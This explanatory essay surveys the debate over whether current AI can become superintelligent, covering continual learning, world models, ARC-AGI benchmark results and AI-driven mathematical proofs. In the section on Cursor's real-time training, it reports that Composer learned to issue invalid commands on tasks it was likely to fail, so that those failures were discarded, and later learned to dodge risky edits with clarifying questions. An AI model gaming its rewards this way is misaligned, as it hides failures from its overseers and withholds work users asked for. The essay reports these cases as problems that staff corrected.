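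Fallah and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a task that is mostly about habits. Their model, also small, had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them and changed tactics as it improved. The rule-following model succeeded 27.2% of the time with no learning, 24.1% with past examples in context and 75.2% with self-distillation. Self-distillation had slightly lowered the average in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment. Here, it also led to less forgetting than using examples in context. But Fallah and colleagues tested their own system on a single type of task with 100 scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about work in general.

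Written memory has had successes too. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent using the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often when it could store corrections and the outcomes of its work as when it searched a fixed set of documents. With this memory, it also solved 22 of 84 tasks that had previously gone unsolved. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that frozen models can learn from experience to some extent. They learn unevenly over tens of tasks, and the best method depends on the task.

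### A deployed model that keeps changing

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models based on how people use them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how it trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on which suggestions users accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extend the method to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

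The measured gains were small. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Training on the feedback also led to two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

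Composer's weights do change after deployment, but it doesn't learn like the employee Patel had in mind. It learns what users like on average rather than how one company works, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Each update also takes billions of tokens, while a human editor can learn from one remark.

### How much experience does a learner need?

Sample efficiency is the amount of skill a model gains from a given amount of data. It is separate from how long the model retains what it learns. A model could update its weights every night and still need a thousand corrections to learn what a person learns from one. It could also learn something from a single example in its context and lose it an hour later.

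Driving is the usual example for comparing how people and AI systems learn. According to Transformer's overview, its writer got a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours of driving, while Waymo's system has driven over 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 130,000 times as much practice on real roads.

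The comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total includes miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers, and the company needs a safer driver than a teenager who has just passed a test. By 16, a person has also spent years watching moving objects and guessing what other people will do, with a brain that evolution prepared for both. Minutes after birth, babies already prefer looking at patterns that resemble faces. Evolution did not prepare us for other tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world".

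Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, something people do very quickly. But much of that speed comes from prior knowledge, because people already know what ladders, keys and monsters do. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, disguised such objects in a simple game, and the time people took to finish it rose from a minute or two to about twenty minutes.

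Evolution can't be the whole explanation, though. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn both from far fewer examples than models need, which suggests that the brain has a better general method of learning. Language is an intermediate case. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits models to 100 million words of training data, about as many as a child has encountered by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on roughly 10,000 times as many, though it also learned about law, chemistry and many other subjects that children don't know.

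An AI can do without good sample efficiency where experience is easy to get in large amounts, as when it attempts a million proofs or plays a million games in simulation. But it can't run a million drug trials or see a million years of one company's sales. In fields like these, a system that needed far more examples than a person would have to make up for it with knowledge from elsewhere.

### Sutton and Silver's stronger claim

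In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) go further than Patel, who argued that models need to learn on the job to be good employees. They argue that AI that only imitates people is unlikely to become superhuman in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in existing human data. They add that developers will soon have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

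Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in human feedback. If people reward an AI for actions that look good to them in advance, it can't discover a strategy they underrate. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained to reason from the human thought of an earlier time. If it had learned from the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and if from that of 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each view by testing ideas against the world, and an AI would have to do the same.

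They therefore want agents that act over months or years and learn from measured results. For example, a health assistant might get its reward from a user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that the deepest question for AI is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 support part of this argument. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is learning from experience, and models that use it have proved theorems that were not in any existing data. But these models began by imitating human text. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, also began with imitation, starting with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human mathematics before generating a hundred million more. These successes show that adding experience to imitation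 is valuable, but they are not evidence for abandoning imitation, as Silver's new company hopes to do.

Silver and Sutton's argument is also compatible with much of current methods. They believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a good enough foundation, and their definition of reinforcement learning includes adapting in context. A developer could provide the new data they call for by training a model on vast experience and then freezing its weights. That model might be superhuman at mathematics and still forget Patel's preferences at the end of each day, which is why Silver and Sutton also want agents to keep learning for as long as they operate.

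### Evidence from workplaces

If Patel is right, AI should speed up parts of many jobs but raise output much less. Two studies of programmers fit that pattern, but their results could have other explanations.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller requests, so useful output may have grown less than the number of requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

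A gap that large can appear even if the AI writes code perfectly. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30

The remaining work includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code. Human review is therefore a plausible bottleneck, as the title of He and colleagues' paper suggests.

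However, people may need to review a model's work partly because it doesn't learn from experience. A manager checks a new employee's work closely, then checks less as the employee stops making the same mistakes. If a model keeps repeating its mistakes, the manager has to keep checking closely. A company could test this by giving the same model to two groups of teams, letting it remember past reviews in only one group, and seeing whether those teams spend less time checking its work.

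Slow adoption is another possible explanation, and the main one for those who see AI as a normal technology. It fits hospitals better than it fits Patel's case, since he had no regulator or reluctant management to overcome and still hired people. It also fits software companies less well, because they have adopted AI quickly.

Models may also lack skills they would need on the first day of a job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The projects came with full instructions and files and didn't depend on months of experience with a client, so the failures can't have come mainly from an inability to learn on the job. Today's models are much stronger, but in Hong's tests they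 still fell below Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The inability to learn on the job probably does hold models back at work, but no workplace study yet shows how much.

### Would long context and frequent retraining be enough?

An AI doesn't have to learn as people do if its developers can get the same result another way. Models with frozen weights have already solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics suits these models because what is learned is easy to write down. One agent can save a lemma in a file, and another that took no part in proving it can use it. AI research is similar, since most of its results are in code, logs and papers. That is one reason Patel can expect superintelligence by 2030 while insisting that models can't learn on the job.

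Retraining could then move the most useful lessons into the weights. If each new model learned from the successes and failures of millions of copies of the last one, the series of models would improve with experience even though no single model did. Genewein and colleagues think that training on such self-generated experience, in simulation and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of human data relatively smoothly. Yang and colleagues point out that the experience is useful only if the tasks stay varied and solvable and the results can be graded reliably.

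Retraining works less well when lessons are private or few. A company may refuse to let its records train a model that its competitors also use, and one client's taste in video is a tiny signal among billions of tokens. Training a separate adapter for each company or client would avoid both problems, so the experiments with small weight updates matter even though their gains have been uneven.

How much learning from experience superintelligence requires depends on the standard used. An AI could surpass every mathematician without continual learning, but Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, including social skills, where much of what people know comes from knowing each other for a long time. Genewein and colleagues' test, ten years of expert work on one problem, would require a system to build on thousands of its own discoveries. Human scientists pass on their discoveries largely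 through writing, but each new scientist also spends years absorbing what others wrote, which is more like retraining than like looking something up in a file.

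## Can current models handle the unfamiliar?

Notes and retraining prepare a model for situations like those it has already encountered. Some researchers doubt that current models can handle much else. They think language models learn patterns in text without learning how the world that the text describes works, so the models fail when conditions change.

Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, give this claim a precise form. They distinguish two predictions that a system can make about the next state of the world, z′, from its present state, z:

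P(z′ | z) and P(z′ | z, do(a))

P(z′ | z) describes what usually follows z, while P(z′ | z, do(a)) describes what follows if the system intervenes by taking action a. A system can learn from weather records alone that rain tends to follow a falling barometer, but it needs a model of cause and effect to predict that pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

Yuan and Chua argue, without running experiments, that superintelligence requires a stable internal simulation for making predictions about actions, and that language models lack one. The claim is weaker for today's models than for a purely pretrained one, because reinforcement learning trains models on the results of their actions. But they do propose a fair test. An AGI should be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error, without a manual, and revise them if water that was deadly on one level is safe on the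 next.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, as a remedy. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel. If the video shows a car driving past trees, many of those pixels show leaves, and nobody can predict how each leaf will move. LeCun considers the effort to predict them wasted, since what matters is where the car is going.

JEPA therefore predicts a summary of what comes next. An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor P uses the summary of the present observation x to predict the summary of the next one, y. In the version used for planning, the predictor also takes account of an action a. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one:

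‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

The encoder can drop the leaves and keep the car because the training doesn't penalise missing pixels. It could also give every observation the same summary, which would reduce the prediction error to zero but make the system useless. Developers have several ways to prevent this, such as comparing the prediction with the output of a second, more slowly changing copy of the encoder. Knowing what to discard is harder, because leaves that don't matter to a driver might help a sailor judge the wind.

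To plan, the system starts with a goal, such as a picture of a cup on a shelf. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the summary each would produce, and chooses the one whose predicted summary is closest to the goal's. It takes the first action, processes a new observation and plans again. LeCun wants to add higher levels that predict in coarser steps, so that a system could plan a trip to the airport without planning every footstep. According to Transformer, supporters of world models suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect.

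Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. They used the resulting model to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. In 65–80% of attempts, the arms picked up an unfamiliar object and put it where a picture showed. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner based on a video-generating model.

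These results are good evidence that predicting summaries can be efficient and that a robot can learn something useful from watching videos. They are weak evidence about planning in general, because the tasks were short and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for picking up and placing an object. Nobody has shown that the same method can plan a business project or a proof.

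### Does next-token prediction produce a world model?

The Othello and New York experiments both tested whether a transformer can acquire a world model without a design like LeCun's. In the Othello study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small second network, to predict what is on each square from the transformer's internal activity. It was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. When they altered the activity to represent a different piece on one square, the transformer began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

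Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran the New York study in 2024. They reasoned that if two routes lead to the same junction, a network with a coherent map should allow the same onward journeys after either route, but their networks often allowed different ones. When the researchers drew the map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. These errors hardly mattered on normal journeys, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of correct directions fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

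LeCun's side predicts this failure, but the study also offered some support for scaling with better data. A network trained on random wandering, which included examples of what happens after an inefficient turn, handled detours much better than one trained only on the shortest routes.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits that were of little use for anything else.

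These experiments show that a network can predict accurately with either a good world model or a bad one. They all used small networks that were trained on one kind of data and could not reason in writing or check a map against the streets. Current agents can do both, so they can build a world model in their notes or in a program even if their weights hold only a confused one.

### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

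The best-known tests of whether AI can handle the unfamiliar are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs them. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so it tries to measure learning instead of knowledge.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with the colour of its border. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle can therefore be solved without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

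ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). No one explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. This setup is almost exactly Yuan and Chua's game test.

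The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. For a completed level, it is roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed fewer than one level in a hundred.

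### How the scores rose

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this clear evidence that the best models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. That was a reasonable reading of o3, but its score was a poor guide to how later models would do. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

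Progress on ARC-AGI-3 took months. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
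| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | |

The latest figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% in November.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 game replays and the models' reasoning in them. It calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Models also abandoned correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

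Four months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records the order in which to move parts of a mechanism. When Astra could also run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards, then added others for fighting and for predicting patrols. A fourth program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. The navigation network in Vafa's experiment had no opportunity to correct its map in this way.

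### Adaptation, practice or software?

The rise probably came from a combination of a general ability to adapt, training aimed at this kind of test, and the surrounding software.

Models show clear signs of targeted training on ARC-AGI-2. They receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that some models referred to the correct colour for each number without being told it, so they had almost certainly seen ARC data in training. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, ARC Prize's founders describe "preemptive brute forcing", in which companies try to guess every possible task in advance. Targeted training had helped raise the best scores to 40–50% by December 2025.

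Narrow methods can also earn part of the score. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles, for a small fraction of a cent each. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Neither system can hold a conversation or do a job. But both scores are far below Astra's, so such methods are unlikely to explain most of Astra's score.

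ARC-AGI-3 tested whether success on ARC-AGI-2 had made models generally adaptable. In March 2026, models scored under 1% on it. The harsh scoring and minimal software partly explain the low scores, but the scores still suggest that much of the skill had not transferred. Later models may have practised on thousands of similar games. They are unlikely to have memorised the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, but such practice would make those games less unfamiliar. The human testers had a similar advantage, since most had presumably played video games.

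The software around a model (its harness) also greatly affects its performance. In July OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old problems in mathematics but not simple games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and had older material summarised instead of cut off. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

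Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games, and Sol's score rose from 13% to 95%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports that a different harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The public games are easier to prepare for, because anyone designing the software can study them first.

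The adapted setup lets Astra remember its own reasoning, as a human player does, but gives it no information about the games. With that memory, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% without it. Some commentators still dismiss the scores because of the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, for example, contrasts Astra's 99.9% with the 62.7% it scored in ARC Prize's own setup. The software that Zeng and colleagues supplied accounts for more of their result, since it gives the model a scientific method to follow.

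The model also matters. In the same standard setup, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The software didn't change, so the gain must have come from the model, whether from general ability or from practice on similar games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how far the combination can go without a frontier model. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters until it could run offline on a single graphics card, and had it record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. His best entries scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 on the contest's public leaderboards. He did not train the weights on the test games, although his submissions included versions with extra reinforcement learning. He credits the results to many small choices rather than one breakthrough.

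These systems are still transformers with frozen weights, which developers extended with reinforcement learning, memory and code. The gain did not require abandoning this design, and that matters more to the dispute over scaling than where the gain came from. The claim that transformers cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment is no longer tenable for simple environments. ARC-AGI-3 gives much less support to the claim that enlarging a model is enough, because adding memory raised the scores so much.

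### Chollet's reading and the replies

Chollet, long sceptical of scaling, argued that the industry's focus on ever larger models had blurred the difference between memorised skills and general intelligence (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). He expected progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems.

In February 2026, he expected a frontier model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year and warned that scores would "go up fast" if companies targeted the test. After Astra's result in September, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. Commenters reposted both remarks in a Hacker News discussion.

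ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even after AI could finish the games. But with the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

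Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less cautious and presented Astra as the start of the AGI era. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, replied that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still complaining of failures despite the model's perfect score on the benchmark in November.

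Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the result for a different reason. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. Astra's notes and programs support his view that explicit symbols help with reasoning. But a transformer wrote them, so they don't show that developers must build symbolic machinery into a model. Marcus also asked how robust the ability is, and suspects that Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

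ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 do well on it before their developers have had time to practise on it, that will be evidence of general adaptation. If they start near zero again, practice probably explains more of the 2026 gains than one would infer from the scores.

### Physical tasks

The physical world is harder to handle than a turn-based game, because objects slip, sensors give misleading readings and a robot arm can't undo a spill. There is also less training data for it. Transformer reports that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Simulated worlds could give agents more practice, but agents can spend only a few minutes in those generated by Google's Genie 3, and can do little there beyond walking and jumping.

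Robots may not need LeCun's architecture to handle unfamiliar places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence built a robot controller, π0.5, on a model pretrained on images and text. Robots using it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though they still made mistakes. Performance improved as the company trained it on more homes, and with about a hundred it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves. As in the New York experiment, more varied training made the system less brittle. It is still far less capable than a person, who can walk into any house and do whatever needs doing.

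Superintelligence, defined as superiority in nearly all cognitive work, does not require a robot body, and Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about robotics out of their report. But much cognitive work depends on understanding physical things. For example, an experienced surgeon can guide a colleague through an operation over video, predicting what will bleed and noticing when something looks wrong. A superintelligence would have to give better guidance than the best surgeon.

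## Can current models produce original ideas?

The best experts can cope with unfamiliar situations, and they also have ideas that nobody has had before. An old gambling puzzle illustrates four levels of originality. Two players bet money on who will be first to win three rounds of a game, but they have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one.

- Solving a stated problem means working out how to divide the stakes fairly. The leader should get three quarters.
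- Finding a new method is what Pierre de Fermat did in 1654, when he listed the ways the next two rounds could have gone. The leader wins the game in three of the four.
- Choosing a good question means seeing that the value of an unfinished game is worth asking about, as Italian mathematicians had by the 1490s.
- Inventing a concept is what Christiaan Huygens did in 1657, when he turned such calculations into the general idea now called expected value. People could then ask new questions about insurance and many other risks.

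In 2026, AI produced overwhelming evidence of ability at the first level and good evidence at the second. There is much less evidence of ability at the third and fourth.

### Solving stated problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

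By then models were also solving problems that no person had solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. These were roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so most results did not need a huge group of agents.

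djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure of progress. Such lists do have one advantage, because nobody can add the problems that AI finds easy after the fact. But they measure only the first level of originality, since people had already chosen the questions.

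The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. It states that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. According to Anthropic, in August a research version of Claude raised the known minimum share of these zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

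These numbers limit how irregular the primes can be. If no zero has a real part above Θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly

x^Θ

There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring factors that grow slowly, the October result limits the error in the estimate to about 10^21, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^12.

Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis in November, along with the same statement for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and finding no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker accepted them.

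### Finding new methods

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much a solution can owe to a method that people had already developed. The equations describe how a fluid's velocity u and pressure p change:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. The Millennium Prize version allows a smooth outside force, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that OpenAI's agents found a singularity in a flow with such a force. The proof does not settle whether a singularity can form without an outside force.

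Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had supplied the strategy. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, or layers, into one that had a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force could fail to be smooth. A simpler sum shows how that can happen:

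cos(x) + cos(4x)/2 + cos(16x)/4 + …

Every term is a smooth wave, half as high as the one before. But their steepest slopes double, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on, so the sum is too jagged to have a slope anywhere.

The remaining step was to build the layers so that the total force stayed smooth. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI's agents completed the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in 17 more.

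Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster also appeared to suggest that OpenAI or its agents had benefited from his work with Alpöge, and Quanta Magazine reported that the parties gave different accounts. The agents found a step that the strategy's inventors had been unable to find, but they did not have to come up with the strategy itself. A month earlier, Litt (2026) had noted in *The End of Mathematics* that some AI results had a "last mile" flavour, finishing a problem after deep recent work by other people.

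Claude seems to have contributed more to the Riemann proof. According to Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

His main example concerns the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The proof relies on zeros that repeat many times, which have no obvious equivalent for the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum running up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

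If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude supplied a central part of the method. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from a flattering story about Claude, but he was also giving away credit for a famous proof. His timeline begins with an OpenAI result from October, so OpenAI's AI may also have contributed.

Mathematicians disagree about how new the methods are. They had long expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof instead relies on previously hidden connections between old ones, and the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson refers to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", but he was writing within days of the release, before anyone could have studied them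 all.

Another result from the October release is a better example of a new route. In 1970 mathematicians finished proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this to fractions using a suitable definition of the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model proved the theorem for fractions without such a definition.

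A combination of known techniques that experts had missed for decades counts as a new method, and many human breakthroughs are of this kind. Current models can therefore reach the second level, at least in mathematics.

### Choosing good questions

Toby Ord thinks this record leaves out the more important parts of mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he compares automating proof to the earlier automation of arithmetic and algebra, which freed mathematicians for more interesting work. In August 2026, he found very little evidence that AI could "ask powerful questions" or open new fields.

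His argument starts from the number of possible questions. If a line of a journal page holds 80 characters and there are 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10^160 ways to fill it. Even if only one in 10^60 made sense, a machine that settled each in a microsecond would need 10^94 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Mathematicians must therefore find promising questions without considering most of the others.

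Ord also measures how much of a discovery is already in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, asking whether it is true takes 199 bits and the answer supplies one. A good question therefore carries a lot of information, but it doesn't necessarily take more work than the answer. For example, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it took 167 years to find out whether it was true.

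The argument about numbers shows that choosing questions is a real skill, but not that models lack it. A language model also writes sentences without first listing every possible one. Ord's case rests on the absence of evidence, and he says that AI may acquire the skill soon. The later results don't refute him, because they concern questions people had already asked. Riemann's question was very old, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes problem as unresolved for roughly 90 years.

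Patel accepts Ord's observation but draws the opposite lesson. Patel argues that if AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions, then a system can be enormously capable without that ability. This is a good reply to people who dismiss AI's progress because it lacks the ability. It is a weaker reply to the claim that superintelligence needs the ability, because the best mathematicians have it and a superintelligence would have to outperform them. Patel's reply matters more if AI research consists mainly of well-defined problems.

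Patel also concedes that AI has made more progress on work that is easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they were 78 of 372 results, or 21%. Most of the other results are general proofs, though, rather than the new theories that Patel contrasted with counterexamples.

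AI already chooses some questions. Writing a long proof involves deciding which smaller statements to prove along the way, and their usefulness becomes clear as the proof develops. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August, it failed but made progress on the share of zeros instead. That was a sensible change of target but not an original one, since mathematicians had been trying to raise the same figure for decades.

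The evidence is less encouraging when AI chooses its own questions. Litt reports that some people now produce several short papers a day, which hardly anyone reads, by asking a coding agent to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work. He also found models and their users converging on the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. This overlap gives no sign that models choose varied problems, though it doesn't prove that they lack imagination, since famous problems attract human mathematicians too.

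Working mathematicians also notice the difference between proving theorems and the rest of the job. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it can do some tasks in minutes that used to take hours. The job also includes thinking up theorems and making the results clear, and AI is still bad at some parts of it.

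### Judging research ideas

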